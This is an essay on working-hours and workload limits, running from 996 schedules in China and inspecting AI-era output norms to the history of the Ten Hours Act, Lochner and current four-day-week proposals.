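In August 2021 the Supreme People's Court and the labor ministry published ten model cases to guide courts and arbitrators. In one, a courier company had dismissed an employee named Zhang during his trial period for refusing to work 996 for 8,000 yuan a month. The arbitrators held that the schedule was illegal and awarded him a month's pay.

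The fine for exceeding the overtime limit is between 100 and 500 yuan per worker. On Zhang's salary, overtime at the legal rates would have been about 7,000 yuan a month, so a company that ran 996 without paying overtime saved at least fourteen times the maximum fine every month. Workers can claim the money through arbitration, but few will while they want to keep the job. The only legal union federation answers to the Communist Party, and managers often run its company branches.

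Some companies did shorten hours. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, stopped requiring staff to work every other Sunday that August, although about a third of them had opposed the change in an internal survey, and many lost pay. Yet the average working week in Chinese companies rose from about 46 hours in 2019 to about 49 in 2023, according to official figures. That average includes factories, so it can't show what happened in technology offices. The drone maker DJI began sending staff home in early 2025, but only at nine in the evening.

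### What an inspector of output norms would look at

An inspector who wanted to know whether a norm was too high would first ask where it came from. A joint timing of the work is a good answer, and the output of last month's fastest person is a bad one. The next step is to check whether the assigned work fits into the time available:

load = (tasks assigned × agreed time per task) ÷ (paid time − meetings and other duties)

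Suppose a reviewer has 24 changes to check in a 40-hour week, at an agreed 90 minutes each, and spends eight hours in meetings. She has 36 hours of checking to fit into 32 hours, a load of about 1.13, so she must rush, skip a meeting or stay late. The inspector can calculate this without a record of how fast she typed. The weak point is the agreed time. If employer and staff have never agreed one, the inspector will have to time some work or use a figure from a similar firm.

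AI tools could supply far more detail, because their logs record when each person sent a prompt, how long an agent ran and how many results somebody approved. That would expose evening work and impossible deadlines, but a manager could use the same data to rank people minute by minute, as many warehouses already do with scanners. If limiting pressure requires constant monitoring, it might make workers more anxious.

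Workers also learn to fake the activity that logs record. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees for faking keyboard activity. Employers can cheat too, for example by splitting one task into three so that the time allowed for each looks generous.

The deeper problem is that logs count output, while the harm comes from effort. Two claims clerks may both settle 24 claims in a day, one with simple cases and a good tool, the other with awkward cases and by working through lunch. Even with excellent logs from the company that doubled its output, He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better tools from that of harder work.

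The cheapest way to measure effort is to ask people. The European Working Conditions Survey has long included questions about how often people work at very high speed or to tight deadlines. An employer could ask its staff the same questions twice a year, anonymously, and publish answers only for groups of ten or more. Workers who want a lower norm might exaggerate, so a bad result should prompt an inspection but not count as proof of a breach.

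Inspectors can also do without continuous records by sampling. Suppose a team's reviewers exceed their limit in one week out of five. If an inspector picks ten of their individual weeks at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

Ten weeks of records would therefore probably be enough to catch an employer that regularly broke the limit. Nobody would have to store a year of everyone's keystrokes, and sampling would be easier to defend in Germany, where the Federal Labour Court rejected permanent monitoring of claims staff.

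### A record with four entries

For office work with AI, four entries would cover most of what an inspector needs.

| Entry | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 9:00 to 17:30, and 20:10 to 20:25 | evening work, short rest |
| Tasks assigned | 24 changes, six of them large | a load that doesn't fit the paid time |
| Target and its source | 20 a week, from a joint timing on 1 March | a norm copied from the fastest worker |
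| Breaks taken | 12:40 to 13:00 | a pace that leaves no time for lunch |

The record should leave out keystrokes, screenshots, the text of prompts and time spent on each task. An inspector who suspects something worse can ask for the tool logs for particular weeks. The third entry matters most for people with unwritten norms, like the analyst, because it would show whether the employer had disclosed one. If the employer leaves it blank, the law could follow the pottery case and accept her account of what her manager expected unless the employer disproves it.

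The employer should keep the record, because it has the duty and the payroll system, but it should not hold the only copy, because a record that only the employer controls is poor evidence. The worker should get a copy every week and be able to add a correction that nobody can delete. A works council or union should see the figures for each team, and individual records if the worker agrees. Where there is neither, the payroll company or the state labour office could hold a sealed copy for inspectors to compare with the employer's version.

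The law would also have to bar managers from using the record to rank, discipline or dismiss anyone, and courts should refuse to admit it as evidence for those purposes. Managers will still see the record, and some will remember who took long breaks. Deleting the individual entries after four years, the period Spain chose, would limit the damage a little.

A fine should grow with the number of people affected and the number of weeks, and should exceed what the employer gained. If an employer saves $500 a month by overloading a reviewer and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the fine must be more than $5,000 for each month to make obeying cheaper. Few legislatures will go that high for a first offence, so raising the chance of discovery is usually easier, and a second copy of the record does this at little cost.

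Filling in the four entries might take two minutes a day, or about 0.4% of working time in a forty-hour week. A software company that already timestamps every pull request would have little reason to call that a burden. A design studio with six staff might find it burdensome, but it could keep its record on paper.

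## Getting a limit adopted

Even if a limit is clearly worded and its records are easy to keep, lawmakers still have to pass it. In December 1831 the MP Michael Sadler introduced a bill for a ten-hour day in British textile mills. Parliament passed one in 1847, after the campaign had suffered several defeats and changed leaders twice. The supporters who got it passed agreed on little else, and some owned mills.

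### The alliance behind the Ten Hours Act

Textile workers campaigned through local groups called Short Time Committees, but few of them could vote, so they needed allies who could. Gash (1973), in *The Ten Hours Act and its Supporters*, lists several Tories, an Anglican parson and John Fielden, a Liberal mill owner who took charge of the 1847 bill. Many bishops came to the House of Lords to support it. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, disliked these alliances. In *The Ten Hours' Bill* he counted bankers, shipowners and landowners among the campaign's supporters, and attributed their support to the threat that industry posed to them. He also complained, rather harshly, that the act's benefits to workers, such as more sleep, were merely physical.

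In 1846 Parliament gave landowners a new grievance by repealing the Corn Laws, the duties that kept grain prices high, as manufacturers had long demanded. Repeal also weakened the case against shorter hours because, according to the history site The Peel Web, many free traders had argued that cutting hours would be ruinous while the duties lasted. Harbor, in *Why was legislation to improve factory conditions enacted between 1833 and 1850*, adds that a trade slump had already shortened the day in many mills. Owners therefore had less to lose from a legal limit in 1847.

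Much of the argument was about profit. Nassau Senior, an Oxford economist, maintained that mills made all their profit in the last hour of the day. That could be true only if an owner saved nothing by stopping early. In practice some costs, such as rent, stayed fixed and others fell with output. If output falls in line with hours, the arithmetic is:

fall in profit = share of hours lost × (profit + fixed costs)

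Toms and Shepherd (2017), in *Accounting and social conflict*, worked this out from the private ledgers of the Ashworth brothers, who opposed the bill. The ledgers imply a yearly profit of £2,712 and fixed costs of £2,502. Cutting the week from 69 hours to 60 removes 13% of the time, so the brothers stood to lose about £680, a quarter of their profit. For the debate, they put their fixed costs at £4,872, which raised the loss to more than a third. Both estimates of the loss assume that nobody works faster in a shorter day, which Gardner's trial in Preston soon made doubtful. But even on honest accounts, the Ashworths had reason to object.

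Opponents of the ten-hour day had used their accounts effectively in 1833. Robert Hyde Greg, whose family owned several mills, gave a government commission the figures for one mill in one poor year, although the family's mill at Bury was far more profitable. Edward Tufnell, an official on the commission, then cited the accounts of an unnamed business as evidence that the whole trade made little money. Toms and Shepherd have since matched Tufnell's figures to Greg's private ledgers. The Short Time Committees expected a whitewash and boycotted the commission, so hardly anybody contradicted Greg. The law that followed left out the ten-hour day.

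By the 1840s some mill owners supported the campaign. William Kenworthy of Blackburn published a pamphlet showing that a 60-hour week would add a farthing, a quarter of a penny, to the cost of a yard of cloth. Fielden cited the figure in Parliament and asked whether the country was so near ruin that a farthing would finish it. Profits did not collapse after the law passed. In samples of cotton firms, the return on capital averaged 6.6% from 1836 to 1847 and 11.8% from 1849 to 1860, though the second period was a boom, so the rise can't be credited to the law.

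Kenworthy and Fielden had business reasons for their position. Power looms were putting handloom weavers out of work in their districts, where rioters had attacked machinery in 1826. Fielden was turning away scores of weavers every week and thought a shorter day would make jobs for some of them. His mills also had a long tradition of ten-hour days, and he wanted his competitors to bear the same cost. Greg and the Ashworths were short of workers, had spent heavily on housing to attract them, and feared foreign competition. Owners in the same trade wanted opposite laws mostly because of where their mills stood and what other work their workers could find.

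*Capital* explains why the owners on Fielden's side couldn't act alone. *Collective action, opportunism, and class agency under ineffective state enforcement* (2020) summarises Marx as arguing that mill owners as a group would have gained from not wearing out their workers, but competition pushed each owner to overwork them. Marx also thought that a law alone couldn't fix this while inspection was weak, and that owners obeyed the law because organised workers could punish those who cheated.

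Anyone who wants to limit AI-driven workloads would benefit from finding an employer like Kenworthy. Employers hold the figures on review times, staffing and what the tools cost, and without those figures a campaign will have to dispute numbers it can't check. If one firm published what it cost to give each reviewer enough time, that would help more than another survey of tired workers.

### Rivals who would pay more

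Some employers may support a limit because it hurts their competitors more. The economist Howard Marvel made this case about the 1833 act in *Factory Regulation* (1977). Large mills ran on steam, but many small ones ran on rivers that froze, flooded or dried up. The owners of these mills wanted children to work long hours to make up the lost time. Limiting children's hours would raise the small mills' costs and cut their output, which would suit the large ones. Jane Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) also reports Marvel's finding that inspectors penalised small mills disproportionately, though he wasn't sure whether the cause was the big owners' influence or the small owners' behaviour.

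Nardinelli's own estimates fit part of this account. *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) estimates that children made up about 14% of the workforce in steam mills and 21% in water mills in 1835. According to Harbor, the idea of government inspectors also came from the manufacturers who testified to the 1833 commission. But the act let water mills recover some of their lost time, which would be odd if it was meant to ruin them. And Greg, whose evidence did much to shape the result, ran a water-powered mill that depended on children. Marvel's argument probably explains why some large owners tolerated the act better than it explains why Parliament passed it.

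If large firms had already begun to give up child labour, the act may also have changed less than its supporters hoped, as Nardinelli argued. Figures that Tuttle reproduces are hard to reconcile with either Nardinelli's view or the view that the law reduced child labour. The share of cotton mill workers who were under 13 fell from 13.4% in 1835 to 4.7% in 1838, just as inspectors began enforcing the act, although owners now had a reason to hide young children. By 1869, with the law still in force, the share had risen to 10.4%.

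A limit is easiest to pass when the strongest firms already meet it, but such a limit also changes the least. A software company with a large budget for automated checking might support a cap of 20 reviews a week for each person, knowing that smaller rivals would have to hire. Legislators could accept its support without letting it draft the exemptions. They should also ask for the cost of compliance per worker at a firm of 20 people and at a firm of 2,000. Throndson's *A Question of Principle or Degree* recounts the MP William Stansfield's 1847 warning that small manufacturers could make up for lost labour only with machinery they couldn't afford. Small software firms could make a similar complaint about AI subscriptions.

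### Children, then women, then men

The campaigners wanted shorter hours for men, but they asked for limits on children's hours. Most MPs accepted that the state should protect people who couldn't look after their own interests, and few thought that this included grown men. Since a mill could hardly run without its young helpers, limiting children's hours would in practice limit everybody's. A public meeting in Leeds in 1831 openly resolved that a restrictive act would help by "calling into employment many adult males".

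It didn't work as planned, because the 1833 act let owners use two sets of children in one day and keep the men working. In 1844 Parliament added women to the protected group, on the theory that they weren't free agents either, but owners could still use relays to keep the men at work. Even in 1850 Henry Edwards, an MP who wanted the relays stopped, opposed a direct limit on men's hours because he thought it would stop a hard-working man from earning more for his family.

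The tactic won votes that a general limit would have lost, but it also wrote into law the idea that women couldn't judge their own interests, and it gave employers a reason to prefer men for jobs with long hours. A limit on AI-assisted work that started with interns or trainees would carry the same risk. Starting with a task, such as checking software for medical devices, would avoid it, because employers can't escape the rule by changing who does the task.

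American judges drew a similar line between people who could bargain and people who couldn't. New York passed a law in 1895 limiting bakery workers to ten hours a day and sixty a week. A court fined Joseph Lochner, a Utica bakery owner, $50 for letting an employee work longer, and he appealed to the Supreme Court. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905) the justices ruled five to four that the law violated the freedom of employers and workers to make their own contracts. Hansard records an opponent of the Ten Hours Bill making the same argument in the Commons in 1847, that masters and men should settle hours and wages between themselves. The legal historian David Bernstein later argued, much as Marvel had, that large unionised bakeries already worked about ten hours and the law mainly threatened small ones run by recent immigrants.

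The exceptions to *Lochner* show which arguments persuaded the judges. They had already upheld an eight-hour limit for Utah miners in 1898, because mining was obviously dangerous. In 1908 they upheld a ten-hour limit for women in Oregon laundries, after the lawyer Louis Brandeis submitted over a hundred pages of evidence on long hours and health. In 1917 they upheld another Oregon law, which limited both men and women in factories to ten hours a day but allowed three more at time and a half.

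Railroad workers won a limit more directly. In 1916 four unions with about 400,000 members called a national strike for an eight-hour day. Congress passed a law granting it before the strike could begin, and the Supreme Court upheld that law too, without anyone having to show that the engine drivers weren't free agents.

The court abandoned *Lochner*'s reasoning in 1937, so it is no longer much of a legal obstacle to limits on hours or workloads, but it remains influential as a political argument. Rules that let workers agree to longer hours, such as the British opt-out, rest on the same belief that people want the terms they sign.

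### The thirty-hour bill

In December 1932, with about a quarter of Americans out of work, Senator Hugo Black of Alabama proposed a much tighter limit. Newman explains that his bill would have barred goods from interstate trade if the workers who made them worked more than thirty hours a week or six hours a day. Supporters argued that machines had permanently reduced the need for labour and that the remaining work should be shared out. The arithmetic was appealing, since 75 people working 40 hours a week do 3,000 hours of work, enough to give 100 people a 30-hour week.

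The Senate passed the bill by 53 votes to 30 in April 1933. It did not set wages, so a worker cut from 40 hours to 30 at the same hourly rate would lose a quarter of her pay. Employers called the limit unworkable. President Roosevelt worried that it was too rigid, especially for perishable farm products, and his labor secretary, Frances Perkins, wanted minimum wages attached. The House never passed the bill, and Congress instead adopted the recovery law, which let each industry negotiate its own code. The code that disappointed the cotton workers came from this law.

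After the Supreme Court struck that law down, the administration tried again with a combined bill on wages and hours. Black, who knew the Senate, told its drafters to keep the wording simple. The strongest opposition came from Southerners who wanted to keep the lower wages that attracted employers to their region. Some union leaders also disliked it, and a spokesman for the American Federation of Labor called it "bad medicine for us". Members of Congress proposed 72 amendments to weaken it, and a House committee held it up for months.

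A primary election broke the deadlock over the Fair Labor Standards Act. In May 1938 Senator Claude Pepper of Florida campaigned on the bill and won decisively, though it was expected to be unpopular in the South. Three days later, 218 members of the House took two hours and twenty minutes to sign a petition to bring it to a vote. The standard in the Act was forty hours a week instead of thirty, and at first the law covered only about a fifth of workers.

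Black's supporters were right that a slump makes people listen. But people wanted jobs, and the thirty-hour week promised to create them at the expense of workers who were still employed. A campaign that presents shorter hours as the answer to AI layoffs could face the same difficulty, particularly since later studies found that hours limits seldom created jobs.

### Competition between countries

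Congress could stop Southern mills from undercutting Northern ones because both sold across state lines, but no government had that power over the whole world. In 1844 opponents of the Ten Hours Bill warned that mills on the Continent worked longer hours and would take British customers. The threat was smaller than they claimed. John Cowell, one of the 1833 commissioners, had surveyed costs and found that yarn cost significantly more to make abroad. British mills had better machines and more practised workers, so they could withstand a limit that a weaker industry might not have survived.

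The International Labour Organization tried to remove the problem by having countries limit hours together, but Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States never ratified its 1919 convention on hours. France and Italy ratified it on condition that their main competitors did too, so it didn't bind them when the competitors didn't ratify. Britain also had a technical objection. Agreements between unions and employers set its working hours, and some of these, notably on the railways, allowed overtime and Sunday work that the convention didn't. Labour ministers from five countries met in London in 1926 to agree on what the text meant, but Britain still didn't ratify it.

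Several of the same countries had nevertheless already adopted the eight-hour day at home, Germany in the revolution of 1918 and France in 1919. Governments were willing to limit hours when their own workers demanded it, but not to accept a treaty that would prevent them from reversing the limits later.

Trade also sometimes pushed standards up. The economic historians Michael Huberman and Christopher Meissner studied the spread of labour laws before 1914 and found that European countries tended to copy the laws of the countries they traded with. These countries sold each other similar manufactured goods, and one that lagged behind risked losing access to its neighbours' markets. In a 1904 treaty, for example, Italy promised France better factory inspection, and France gave Italian migrants access to its social insurance. Countries in the Americas that exported raw materials faced much less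 of this pressure.

Huberman and Meissner's finding is encouraging for Europe, where the working-time directive already binds 27 countries that trade mostly with one another. It is less encouraging for work done by AI agents and their supervisors. A customer can refuse a shipment of cloth made in a mill with bad hours, but would find it much harder to learn whether the person who approved a piece of code in another country had two hours to read it or five minutes.

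### Shorter weeks and longer days

Several groups now want workers to receive the gains from AI as shorter hours. Vishal Reddy, who runs WorkFour, an American campaign for a 32-hour week, makes the union case for this in Labor Notes' *Labor's Answer to A.I.* He argues that most union demands about AI, such as notice and consultation, are slow, need constant enforcement and excite nobody, whereas every worker can picture a day off. Legislators in 20 states, including a Republican in Maine and a democratic socialist in New York, have introduced shorter-week bills over the past five years.

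Reddy reports that about 80% of workers support a four-day week with no loss of pay, but that is easy to support. Union contracts are better evidence of what unions can get. Local government workers in San Juan County, Washington, won a shorter week when the county said it couldn't afford a decent raise. Staff at the fundraising site Kickstarter won one in 2021, when workers were scarce, and had to strike for 42 days in 2025 to keep it. Car workers and the New York Times' technology staff asked for a shorter week and didn't get it.

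In the US Senate, Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March 2024 to lower the overtime threshold from 40 hours to 32 over four years and forbid employers to cut pay. It expired without a vote when that Congress ended. Senator Bill Cassidy objected that small businesses with thin margins couldn't bear the cost, which is a reasonable concern. An employer who now pays a worker $1,000 for 40 hours would have to pay her $1,000 for 32, or $31.25 an hour. If the employer still needed all 40 hours, the last eight would cost $375 at time and a half, raising her weekly pay by 37.5%. Most software developers would gain nothing, because they are exempt from overtime.

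In August 2025, before a government meeting on productivity, Australia's union federation, the ACTU, called for a four-day week as a way for workers to share in the gains from new technology. Employers' groups objected to the cost, and ministers did not include the idea in the reforms they took from the meeting.

The least expected supporter is OpenAI. In April 2026 it published a 13-page policy paper suggesting that governments encourage employers and unions to try a 32-hour week without loss of pay. NDTV's *OpenAI proposes a four-day work week to share AI productivity gains* quotes the condition that the pilots "hold output and service levels constant". The paper also proposes higher taxes on the wealthy, according to Angelo (2026) in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, and Altman called it a starting point (The Next Web, 2026). By June the company had received more than 400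 responses and was choosing grant recipients, according to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). A firm that sells AI has an obvious interest in showing that its products shorten the working week, and a pilot that an employer can end commits nobody to much.

Other governments have moved towards longer days. In October 2025, after two general strikes, Greece's parliament allowed people to work up to 13 hours a day for one employer on as many as 37 days a year. The extra hours pay 40% more, and the worker must agree. The government pointed out that Greeks could already work 13 hours by holding two jobs. Germany's governing parties agreed in 2025 to replace the daily maximum, normally eight hours and at most ten, with a weekly one, which employers want and unions oppose. European law would still require eleven hours' rest and a 48-hour average. With the 45-minute break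 that German law requires in a long day, the longest possible week would be:

6 days × (24 − 11 − 0.75) hours = 73.5 hours

Few people would ever work that much. But a daily limit is easier to check than an average, as the factory inspectors learned, and a weekly limit would let a manager have someone supervise agents late on Tuesday and Wednesday.

These proposals have one omission in common, whichever way they would move the hours.

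| Proposal | Hours | Output expected |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | premium after 32 a week | no rule |
| OpenAI's pilots | 32 a week | same as before |
| Kickstarter's contract | 32 a week | "100 percent productivity" |
| Greek law | up to 13 a day on some days | no rule |
| German plan | weekly instead of daily maximum | no rule |

If AI speeds up the whole job by 25%, people can produce the old output in 32 hours without working harder. If it speeds the job up by 10%, staff have to find the rest themselves. In the Microsoft trial described earlier, regular users of the assistant saved 3.6 hours a week on email, less than half of the eight hours that such a pilot would remove. A shorter-week agreement could deal with this in one line:

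new weekly norm = old norm × (new hours ÷ old hours) × speed-up from the tools

If AI speeds up work by 10% and the week is cut to 32 hours, the weekly output norm should be 88% of the old one. Employers will prefer to promise a day off in return for 100% of the old output. Unions that accept should at least measure the speed-up before they sign.

### Where a limit could pass now

Hours limits have tended to pass when some profitable firms could live with a common rule, workers were organised, the harm was visible and outsiders couldn't easily take the business. Few campaigns had all four. The American railroads fought the eight-hour day, but they couldn't move their tracks abroad, and a strike would have halted freight and travel across the country. Often a well-known death made the harm visible. Matsuri Takahashi's death made overwork a national issue in Japan before parliament passed its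 overtime cap. Comparing three current kinds of work with the mills gives a rough idea of where a limit on AI-driven workloads might be adopted.

| Work | Employers who might accept a rule | Organised workers | Visible harm | Shelter from outside competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton mills, 1847 | some | yes | yes | a lead in machines and skill |
| Hospital staff checking AI-written notes | possibly | often | yes, to patients | strong |
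| Software reviewers | a few large ones | rarely | little so far | weak |
| Freelance designers | hardly any | no | low pay, seen by few | none |

Hospitals look like the best place to start. Nurses in California already have a numerical limit and a union that defends it, and a patient who dies because someone approved a wrong dose will get more attention than a tired programmer. A limit would be harder to win for software reviewers, since their work can quickly be moved abroad and most have no union.

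Buyers could give them some protection. Two years before the Fair Labor Standards Act, Congress passed the Walsh–Healey Act of 1936, which made firms that sold goods to the federal government pay overtime after eight hours a day or forty a week. The government needed no agreement from other buyers, and a firm that disliked the terms could sell elsewhere. A public hospital or tax office buying software could likewise require a minimum checking time for every change and a limit on each reviewer's load. Suppliers could use the four-entry record described earlier to prove that they complied, and a foreign firm that wanted the contract would have to keep one too.
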